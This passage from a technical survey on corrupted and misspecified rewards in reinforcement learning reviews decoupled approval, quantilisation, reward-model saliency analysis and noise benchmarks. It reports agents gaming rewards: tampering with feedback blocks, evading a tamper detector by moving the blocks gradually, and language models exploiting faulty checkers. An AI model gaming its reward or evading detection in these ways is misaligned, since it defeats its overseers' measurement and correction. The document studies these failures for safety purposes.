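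Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, adapted the idea to deep networks. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor how good the other would be. Suppose pressing a button adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. In ordinary training, the extra 10 makes the agent more likely to press the button. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 counts towards whichever action the agent asked about, so on average it does not favour any action. This only works if the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise only their own scores.

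One test of decoupled approval used a simulated 3D room on the platform introduced in *REALab* (2020). The agent's task is to collect apples, and its feedback is encoded in the distance between two blocks, which it can push. An agent trained in the ordinary way tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and had an average true return of 1.0. An agent trained directly on true rewards averaged 14.8 and disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Agents trained with decoupled approval averaged 11.9 using a form of Q-learning, with tampering in 12% of episodes, and 13.7 using a form of PPO, with tampering in 6%.

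These results are averages over two training runs, and decoupling explains only part of the improvement. The PPO agent got 13.4 even when it asked about the action it was taking, though it tampered in 18% of episodes. Approval scores account for an action's later consequences, so the agent only has to maximize the next score and gains nothing by setting up opportunities to tamper later. The scores also came from a network trained on the true rewards, which is much better information than a designer would usually have.

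Penalizing tampering did not work in the same experiment. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent outside its training data. When they used it to penalize a new agent during training, that agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Knowledge of how rewards vary between neighbouring states can also expose corruption. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually from state to state while corrupt rewards stand out. Its algorithm flags states whose rewards differ too much from their neighbours' and replaces those rewards with cautious estimates. In two grids where a few tiles gave a reward of 11 instead of 6 or 8, PPO collected a true reward of 48 when it learned from the corrupt rewards.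 With the correction it collected 64, the best possible, but training took about twice as many episodes as with true rewards. The designer has to supply the measure of distance between states, and the method would miss an error that rises gradually from state to state.

### Choosing at random among good options

An agent with no second source of information can still avoid relying on a single state. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random among good options instead of taking the best one. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. If the list has 100 states and one is corrupt, the agent has a 1% chance of ending up in the corrupt one, even if that state has the highest observed reward.

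The threshold δ involves a trade-off, because a high one excludes mediocre states but leaves fewer good states to dilute the corrupt ones. Suppose that at least (1 − δ)N of the N states pass the threshold, and that up to q of them are corrupt and truly worth 0. The expected true reward per step is then at least

δ (1 − q / ((1 − δ)N))

The lower bound on the agent's reward per step is largest at δ = 1 − √(q/N), where it equals (1 − √(q/N))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt (q/N = 0.001), the agent gets at least about 0.94 per step, so its regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, the two Bayesian agents can have regret close to 1.

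Ordinary random exploration does not offer this protection. If 99 of 100 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state, an agent that sometimes acts at random will nearly always reach the corrupt one. Quantilisation chooses at random between the two states, so it picks the good one half the time. In most tasks, however, an agent cannot earn rewards by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues give a more general version that chooses among policies that get their rewards from different states, but it must evaluate every possible policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

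Their experiments use a grid of 25 tiles. One tile is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also has one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a true reward of 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. The table shows average true rewards per step. The softmax agent is a Q-learning agent that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher values.

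| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in all three grids, so the problem did not show in its training record. The quantilising agents got far more true reward, but the amount varied widely between runs because an agent that picked the corrupt tile got almost none.

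The results with one goal tile do not fit the theory. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they should admit the goal tiles and the corrupt tile and exclude the empty ones. Choosing evenly among the admitted tiles would give an average true reward of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results are close to this for two and four goals, but with one goal the agent with δ = 0.8 must have ended up on the corrupt tile in about 95% of runs. The theoretical guarantee does not apply to these grids, however, because it requires many more good states than they have.

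Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, made quantilization practical by using human demonstrations. The agent ranks the demonstrations by observed reward and imitates a top fraction of them. If it imitates the top 10%, it takes any given course of action at most ten times as often as the demonstrators did, which limits how much it can exploit an error that people rarely exploit. The guarantee requires a limit on how far the true reward can exceed the observed reward.

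Carey tested this on two simulated control tasks and the Atari game Video Pinball, where an agent can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilising agents earned more true reward than agents that maximised the observed reward in all three tasks. But plain imitation of all the demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilising in Video Pinball and one of the control tasks. In the other control task, which involves a hopping robot, only the agent that imitated the top 1% was clearly better than plain imitation. Most of the protection may therefore have come from staying close to human behaviour.

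### Deep networks and language models

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the boat race into a small grid. The agent is supposed to circle a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, but it can earn just as much by stepping on and off the same arrow. Potential-based rewards would not have this loophole. In a second grid, the agent earns points for each tomato plant that looks watered, and it can put a bucket over its head that makes all the plants look watered.

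Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an extension of DQN, and a policy-gradient agent for a million steps on each task. Both learned to collect observed reward quite well but did badly on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues had expected this because neither agent has a mechanism for handling the problem. They also discuss whether the test is fair, since the agent cannot know that the bucket only changes what it sees rather than switching on a sprinkler. This is a small example of the No Free Lunch argument, and they reply that real designers will face such situations and can give agents other sources of information. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits both grids with language models.

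The problem can get worse as agents become more capable. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) varied network size, training time and other aspects of capability in four environments with faulty rewards. More capable agents often had higher observed reward but lower true reward, and their behaviour sometimes changed suddenly once capability passed a threshold. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source language models and found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate at which they exploited faulty scoring by 32% to 170%.

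The theory has a close counterpart for language models. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training with an automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers but, they assume, never rejects correct ones. The complete training record, including every answer, reward and gradient, is the same whether the accepted answers are all correct or some are wrong. A method that uses only this record therefore cannot detect the errors, or guarantee to reduce them without also losing correct answers. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) proves a similar result for numerical scores. It adds a second score of the same answer, which helps only if the error affects the two scores differently.

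Moya and colleagues supply the missing information through audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. They trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When audits covered a quarter of the accepted answers and training used them to discourage errors, 95.2% were correct. Their theorem guarantees an improvement only if the audits cover every wrong answer that the checker accepts, so the method worked in this experiment with much less information than the theorem requires.

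## Which parts of the observation cause reward errors

The shower and the boat race show that a reward can be right in most situations and badly wrong in a few. Such errors often arise because designers cannot measure the true reward directly, so they compute a substitute from the agent's observation, such as a camera image. A hand-written program responds to the features the designers chose, such as tomato plants that look watered. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict reward, responds to whatever features predicted reward well in its training data, some of which may merely accompany the reward.

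Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the human driver brakes. A model that learns rewards from this driving may reward braking when the light is on, whatever the reason for braking. The light is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with reward but does not cause it. If a spurious feature accompanies the real cause in every training example, a model that relies on the feature fits the data as well as one that relies on the cause, and more data of the same kind does not help. The error appears only when one occurs without the other.

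*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion. Agents can make a similar mistake even when their rewards are correct. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, so an agent may learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

### Three ways to inspect a reward model

When an agent trained on a learned reward fails, its behaviour does not show whether the reward model or the training caused the failure. Michaud and colleagues therefore examine the reward model itself.

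Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the predicted reward R is to each pixel x, using the derivative ∂R/∂x. A large derivative means brightening or darkening the pixel slightly would change the prediction. Larger changes can have effects that the derivative doesn't reflect. For example, if a model outputs 1 whenever a pixel's brightness is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the derivative at 0.9 is zero, even though blacking out the pixel would change the output from 1 to 0.

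An occlusion map shows the effect of blurring a whole region. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed the version that Michaud and colleagues use. For each point in an image I, it computes an altered image

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × B

where B is a blurred copy of I, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. Only that neighbourhood looks blurred. The map records how much the network's output changes between I and I′, for points spread across the image. Covering the region with a grey square would be simpler, but the square adds edges of its own that the network may respond to. A blur mainly removes information about where things are. It has a blind spot, however: blurring a uniformly black area leaves it black, so the map cannot show that a model relies on an object being absent.

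Counterfactual inputs are images that an experimenter edits by hand to test a hypothesis, for example by deleting an object and checking whether the prediction changes. They take more work than saliency maps, so Michaud and colleagues use saliency maps to form hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them. They measure saliency with gradients where single pixels matter and with occlusion maps for Atari, where objects cover blocks of pixels.

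### A gridworld model that penalized visible goals

The first test used a grid of 11 by 11 grey squares, with a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent earns 1 when it moves onto the goal, which it then covers, and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on the true rewards from an expert's play, which is much better data than human feedback usually provides. The model received the images from before and after each move.

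Computing the true reward requires both images, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent is now on it. But the gradients were far larger for the second image than for the first. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model was only detecting whether the second image contained a goal block. This rule is never wrong in the training data, because the block disappears exactly when the agent covers it.

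Tests with edited images supported the guess. When the researchers deleted the goal block, the model predicted a reward close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they showed two goal blocks and the agent had just covered one, the model predicted about 0 instead of 1. With many goal blocks, it predicted a strongly negative reward. The model had thus learned to penalize visible goal blocks instead of detecting that the agent had reached one.

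Surprisingly, this did little harm. In a new grid with goals in both corners, the model's predictions were wrong but still higher when the agent reached a goal (about 0) than the rest of the time (slightly less than 0). Agents trained with PPO on these predictions earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues describe a change that would be disastrous. If the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks when touched, the model would reward the agent for touching it.

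### The ball and the score display

Michaud and colleagues then trained reward models for two Atari games, where the true reward was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The occlusion map was brightest around the ball, which makes sense because the player scores only when the ball is near the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the map was brightest at the score display.

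The games differ in when they update the score on the screen. After each action, the model predicts the reward for that action from the latest four frames. In Seaquest, those frames already show the new score, so the model only has to detect that the digits have changed, not read them. In Breakout, the display changes one step after the reward, so it still shows the old score and doesn't help the model predict the reward.

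When the researchers removed the score from the screen without retraining the models, the Breakout predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier. They then trained PPO agents for 10 million steps on either the true reward or the learned one. The table shows the agents' true return.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
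| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

The learned reward gave worse results in every row, even in Breakout, where the model relied on a sensible feature. The noise in the Seaquest predictions did less damage than one might expect. Removing the score there reduced the return by 24% for agents trained on the learned reward and by 47% for agents trained on the true one. In Breakout, the return on the learned reward fell by 37% even though the predictions had not changed. The change in the predictions was therefore a poor guide to the change in performance, although some of these differences may be due to chance because the figures have no measure of spread.

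### Large changes that do not matter and small ones that do

These results lead Michaud and colleagues to caution that saliency methods treat all changes in the predicted reward as equally important, while a policy depends on how the rewards of different options compare. Suppose an agent can stay in one of two rooms, with predicted rewards of 1.00 and 0.98. If blurring a region raises both predictions by 3, the region will be bright on the saliency map, but the agent will still prefer the first room. If blurring another region lowers only the first prediction by 0.03, that region will barely show on the map, but the agent will now prefer the second room.

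Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, tried to remove the irrelevant differences before anyone inspects the reward. Potential-based shaping does not affect which policy is best, so they trained a second network to find the shaping that makes a reward as simple as possible, for instance by bringing most of its values close to zero. When they disguised a single goal reward with shaping in a 10-by-10 grid, the method recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations still looked noisy afterwards, and since no potential-based shaping could explain that noise, it probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards.

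### Maps of rewards and maps of policies

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) had already drawn similar maps for learned Atari rewards. They trained their reward models on 12 playthroughs of each game, ranked from worst to best. During training, they covered the score and the number of lives so that the models could not use them to predict reward, and in Seaquest they also hid the oxygen meter and the count of rescued divers. To make the maps, they moved a 3-by-3 patch of background colour across the frames and measured the change in predicted reward.

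With the score hidden, the Seaquest model responded to nearby enemies and the submarine. The Breakout model responded mostly to the remaining bricks and less to the ball, unlike the one that Michaud and colleagues trained. This is probably because the two Breakout models had different tasks. The ball helps predict whether the player has just scored, while the number of bricks left is a better measure of how well a long stretch of play has gone.

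Brown and colleagues thought the maps suggested that their models had learned relevant features, but an agent could still play badly when its model's map looked sensible. In Hero, the model responded to the player's character, the maze and the walls, yet the agent trained on it scored 0, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration. In Q\*bert, the predicted rewards matched the true ones poorly when the play was better than the demonstrations. By repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, the agent still scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration.

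The best-known demonstration of occlusion maps concerns policies, not rewards. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame to encode the action that an expert agent would choose. They trained one group of agents to imitate the expert with these hints and a control group to imitate it with random ones. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. The maps showed that the first group relied on the hints. When 31 students compared two agents, 36% picked the control agent as more robust before seeing the maps and 58% picked it afterwards.

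This experiment shows that an occlusion map can find a shortcut. But the agents learned from the expert's actions and received no rewards, so the experiment gives no evidence about reward errors. An agent's reward model might depend on the score display even if its policy ignores the display, and an occlusion map of the policy would not show that dependence.

Saliency maps are also easy to overinterpret. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 46 claims about agents' behaviour that researchers had based on such maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. They tested the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels through the bricks. One agent's map was bright around a tunnel, but when they moved the tunnel, the bright area did not follow it. They recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing these by changing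 the game itself, since blurred frames are unlike anything the network saw in training.

### Atari agents trained on learned rewards

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents based on DQN on nine games without access to the game's rewards. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each 1.7 seconds long, and chose the better one. In most experiments the annotator was a program that used the true score. The reward model learned to predict these choices with the formula

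P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If R₁ is larger by 1, the first clip has a 73% chance of being preferred.

The reward model recalculated the rewards whenever the agent drew a batch from its replay memory, so improving the model also corrected the rewards for old experience. The researchers had to black out the score display carefully because the agents also learned from human demonstrations. A slight mismatch between the blacked-out areas in the demonstrations and in the agent's own frames once reduced scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

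The agents did better with the learned reward than with the true one in Pong (19 points against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500), and worse in the other seven games. They scored 85 against 310 in Breakout and 500 against 12,400 in Seaquest. The learned reward was at a disadvantage because the annotator judged less than 1% of the agent's steps. Choosing the better of two clips also doesn't show how much better it is, so a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 in the same way as to one worth 100. In Seaquest, the reward model did not learn how much more bringing divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies. The agent never learned to surface, partly because the penalty for ending a game was too small.

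Human annotators introduced a different kind of error. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips where the player hit the ball over clips where the player scored, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. They also mislabelled 5% to 10% of clip pairs, which made little difference in most games but seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

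The clearest failures came when Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed. When annotators kept giving feedback, they could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation. A reward model that is accurate for one agent's play may therefore be wrong for a new agent's.

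### Accurate reward models that fail

A reward model can have this problem even when its accuracy on held-out data is high. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. The comparisons contained no mistakes, and the inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward.

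| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the reward model gave the failing policy a higher reward than the policy trained on the true reward, so the training algorithm did not cause the failures. The reaching robot, for example, folded its arm and spun. In the training data, faster arm movement went with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight looks minor on a gradient map, but a spinning arm moves far faster than any arm in the data, and the small weight multiplied by a very high speed outweighs everything else. Judging how much damage a feature can do therefore requires knowing both its gradient and how far the agent can change it.

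Removing speed and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help with feeding, where the main error involved a relevant input. Nearly all the training examples showed the spoon approaching from the front, so the model learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth, which kept falling as the spoon moved past the patient's head.

Hiding relevant information can be just as harmful. In another version of the feeding task, the reward model could not observe the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. An agent that had the same limited view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. So an observation can contain enough information to choose good actions but not enough to compute the reward.

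### Vision-language models as reward models

Designers increasingly use vision-language models, which process both images and text, to judge whether an agent has followed a written instruction. These models can produce false positives, which reward behaviour that did not follow the instruction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied models that score how closely a video matches an instruction. The models gave high scores even when the researchers reversed the video, negated the instruction or showed only half of a two-part task. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs. Across three games, agents given extra rewards by these models scored 41% to 49% below an agent given extra rewards for exploring, while an agent with no extra rewards scored 28% below the exploring agent.

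Huang and colleagues also found that small false rewards scattered over the map did more damage than missing rewards when each affected the same share of the map. They caution that their tasks, where true rewards are very rare, may exaggerate the effect.

Newer models still make such mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of placing it there, and 2 out of 5 to one that had successfully opened a drawer. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut collected more and more predicted reward without completing the task. *VLAW* (2026) found that asking a model for a yes or no on whether a task had succeeded produced too many false positives. Counting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8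 substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled videos.

False positives are harder to notice when true performance improves at the same time. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using the reward model Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the true outcome instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

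Beforehand, Robometer had scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognize. For failures that opened the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, little better than chance. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one, so its scores reflected the type of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

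Luo and colleagues explain why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Suppose training maximizes reward minus a penalty of strength β for departing from the initial policy. The best policy then multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the overall average was 0.32, so both became more common and the low-scoring failures became rarer. Designers can compare these averages before training by scoring a few hundred attempts by the initial policy.

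The remedy is an automated form of counterfactual input. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction does not mention back where it started, then renders new images for Robometer to score. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, because the images show that drawer unmoved. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about the same as when the true outcome was used as the reward. A physical robot also benefited. It failed by opening the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after ordinary Robometer training, and in 11% after training with the altered images. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, did not work because the robot often nudged other drawers while opening the right one.

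## How robustness is measured and how performance falls

Experimenters measure robustness in environments whose true rewards they know, because outside a laboratory nobody knows exactly how wrong an agent's rewards were. They corrupt the rewards during training and judge the agent by the true ones. They repeat this at several error rates to see how quickly performance falls, and with several random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's initial weights and random choices) to see how much of the difference is due to chance.

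### Measures of the damage

The simplest measure is the final score, the average true return near the end of training, but it depends on when training stops. An agent that learns slowly can have the same final score as one that has learned the wrong behaviour, although more training would help only the slow one. A learning curve, which plots true return against training steps, can distinguish the two because the slow agent's curve is still rising. Theory predicts slow learning under zero-mean noise and wrong behaviour under a large enough bias, so the shape of the curve is a clue to whether noise or bias caused the low score.

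A final score on CartPole can include episodes from well before the end of training. In CartPole, a simulated cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 per step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. Wang and colleagues trained agents on it for 10,000 steps and reported the average score over the last thirty episodes. An agent that balances the pole for 187 steps per episode takes about 5,600 steps to complete thirty episodes, more than half of its training. If these were training episodes, as seems likely, its average includes much of the period when it was still learning. For an agent that drops the pole after 17 steps, the last thirty episodes cover only about 500 steps.

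Researchers can compare results across games with different score scales by dividing an agent's score by the score of the same agent trained on true rewards. This ratio makes sense only if a score of zero means complete failure. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) tested PPO on Reacher, where a simulated arm loses points for the distance between its tip and a target. PPO averaged −4.9 with clean rewards and −31.4 with one kind of noise, so the ratio would be 641% even though the noisy agent did far worse. Subtracting a random policy's score from both numbers before dividing avoids this problem.

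Chen and colleagues also count the settings, out of 48, in which each method scores within 5% of the best. These counts show how the methods compare with each other, but not how well each one withstands corruption, since a method could lead in all 48 settings and still lose most of its clean score in each.

### What a noise rate means

Papers often label their results with a noise rate of, say, 0.3, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Wang and colleagues build their confusion matrix C from a noise weight ω:

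C = (1 − ω) I + ωN

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every reward unchanged, and N determines which reward replaces each corrupted one. For what they call symmetric noise, N has ones on the opposite diagonal, so it swaps the highest reward with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. If there are only two possible rewards, ω is the flip rate. Pong has three (−1, 0 and 1), and this matrix maps 0 to itself, so only the rewards for points won or lost can change sign. The many steps without a reward stay correct.

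Wang and colleagues released their code as *RL with Perturbed Rewards*. Its documentation includes an Atari example with a noise weight of 0.2 and this opposite-diagonal matrix. The CartPole example instead uses the weight as an error rate for positive rewards. CartPole's only true reward is 1, so the researchers added −1 as a false reward, and the weight is the probability that a 1 arrives as −1.

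Another of their settings fills each row of N with random numbers that sum to 1. A reward can then be replaced by itself, so the flip rate is lower than ω. With two possible rewards, the flip rate is half of ω on average.

Chen and colleagues use the same symbol for the share of rewards replaced by a different value chosen at random. In another test, which they took from Romoff and colleagues, the symbol is the share of rewards replaced by a random number between −1 and 1. The table shows what happens to a true reward of 1 under these definitions when the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1. The middle column assumes the other two values are equally likely.

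| Share of rewards replaced | Average if replaced by the opposite value | Average if replaced by either other value | Average if replaced by a random number from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.40 | −0.05 | 0.30 |

When 70% of rewards are corrupted, replacing them with their opposites turns a good reward into a clear penalty on average, while replacing them with random numbers only shrinks it. An agent that tolerates 70% noise in one paper may therefore have faced an easier problem than an agent that fails at 50% in another.

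The effect of corruption also depends on the number of possible rewards. Chen and colleagues divide the range of rewards into 6, 10 or 16 intervals and corrupt a reward by moving it to another interval. If each of n evenly spaced values is replaced with probability ω, and every other value is equally likely to replace it, the corruption multiplies the expected difference between two rewards by 1 − ωn/(n − 1). At ω = 0.7, this leaves 16% of the difference with 6 values and 25% with 16. Chen and colleagues also expect learning to be harder with fewer intervals, but their reason is that the false rewards are then spread less evenly.

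Results for noise added to the reward can also mislead, because the same amount of noise can be small in one task and large in another. Chen and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2 to four tasks. With clean rewards, PPO earns about 2.6 per step in HalfCheetah, which simulates a two-legged running robot, and loses about 0.1 per step in Reacher, which simulates a robot arm. A standard deviation of 1.5 is therefore a little over half the size of the typical reward in HalfCheetah and 15 times its size in Reacher.

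### Clipping, seeds and misleading plots

Because DQN clips its rewards, an experimenter has to decide whether to add noise before or after clipping. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 is negligible when added after clipping. But adding it before clipping turns each reward of zero into a tiny positive or negative number, which clipping then replaces with 1 or −1. Most steps in an Atari game have a reward of zero, so nearly the whole reward signal becomes random. Wang and colleagues avoid this by corrupting rewards that are already clipped.

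Small numbers of runs are another weakness. Wang and colleagues average three runs for the scores in their tables, while Chen and colleagues average 20 or 50. Scores can vary widely between runs even when the rewards are correct. Gao and colleagues tested soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network alongside Q-networks and gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Over ten runs on the one-legged robot Hopper, it averaged 2,552 with a standard deviation of 320. With that spread, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 800 points either side of the average for three runs, 230 for ten and 90 for fifty. With only three runs, a researcher could easily miss a loss of a quarter of the score, or find one that did not exist.

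The obvious reason for using so few runs is training time. According to the documentation of *RL with Perturbed Rewards*, training an Atari policy takes one or two days on a graphics card that was common at the time. Testing one game at nine noise rates with three seeds takes 27 such runs, not counting runs with clean rewards or corrections.

When rewards are corrupted, a plot of observed return can rise while the agent gets worse at its task. If 70% of CartPole's rewards arrive as −1 instead of +1, each step averages −0.4. An agent that balances the pole for all 200 steps then observes a return of about −80, while one that drops it after 17 steps observes a higher return of about −7.

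Corrupted rewards can also make an agent look worse than it is. If 30% of the rewards at a maze's goal change sign, an agent that reaches the goal as reliably as before loses 60% of its observed return. Only a plot of true return can distinguish a decline in the agent's performance from an error in the measurement.

### Rewards in Robust Gymnasium

Most researchers write their own code for corrupting rewards, so their definitions of corruption differ. Robust Gymnasium, a benchmark from Gu and colleagues, offers a common set of disturbances, although not every task supports every kind. Its module between the environment and the agent alters the reward the agent observes, but the objective is still the sum of the true rewards.

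The module has random and adversarial modes. In the random mode, it adds Gaussian noise with a chosen mean and spread, or uniform noise with chosen limits. In the adversarial mode, a second program chooses disturbances to lower the agent's performance. Gu and colleagues include a version where a language model receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and outputs false values for the agent. The disturbance can occur at every step, once per episode or at other intervals.

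The random mode covers only some kinds of reward corruption. If the noise has the same distribution at every step, it only adds a constant to the expected reward. In tasks with episodes of fixed length, the test then mainly measures how well an agent copes with variance. To test errors like those in the shower example, or flips whose effect depends on the true reward, experimenters need the adversarial mode or their own code.

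Gu and colleagues distinguish disturbed rewards from a disturbed environment, which can have a different reward function that the agent is supposed to optimize. They also report that existing algorithms often did badly on hard tasks when a disturbance affected only one part of the process, but this finding covers observations, actions and environments as well as rewards.

### CartPole and Atari without correction

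Wang and colleagues tested a correction that replaces each observed reward with a surrogate reward. The results for their uncorrected agents, which served as the comparison, are still among the few that cover several algorithms and games at matching noise rates. The table shows the uncorrected agents' scores on CartPole, where the maximum is 200. The cross-entropy method tries random variations of a policy and keeps the best, without estimating values. Dueling DQN is a version of DQN that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action.

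| Algorithm | 10% of rewards flipped | 30% of rewards flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 170.0 | 134.9 |
| SARSA | 165.2 | 144.4 |
| DQN | 187.2 | 173.4 |
| Dueling DQN | 187.8 | 168.6 |
| Cross-entropy method | 98.1 | 28.8 |

At a flip rate of 70%, DQN's score fell to 17.2. A controller that moves left or right at random keeps the pole up for roughly 20 steps, so the agent had either learned nothing useful or learned to let the pole fall.

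Both the mild losses and the collapse fit the theory of biased rewards. Dropping the pole becomes the best policy for the observed reward only when more than half of the rewards flip. When 10% or 30% of them flip, balancing is still the best policy, and the noise only makes it harder to find in 10,000 steps. At 70%, DQN still scored only 15.6 when the rewards were averaged to reduce their variance, as expected if the problem was the sign of the average reward and not the variance.

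Clean scores would show how much of the milder loss is due to the noise, but Wang and colleagues report them only as learning curves. The cross-entropy method's 98.1 could be due to the noise, or the method could be too slow to learn the task in 10,000 steps.

They also trained PPO on seven Atari games, for 30 million steps in Pong and 50 million in each of the others. Outside Pong, the clipped rewards were 0 or 1, so a flip either removes a true reward or adds a false one. The table shows the scores for five of the games. In the middle column, 30% of the true rewards are removed and 10% of the zeros become false rewards.

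| Game | 10% flipped both ways | 30% of ones and 10% of zeros flipped | 30% flipped both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,815 | 893 | 543 |
| Carnival | 1,239 | 842 | 920 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 | 251 | 2,600 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,709 | 1,151 | 1,110 |
| Seaquest | 849 | 716 | 728 |

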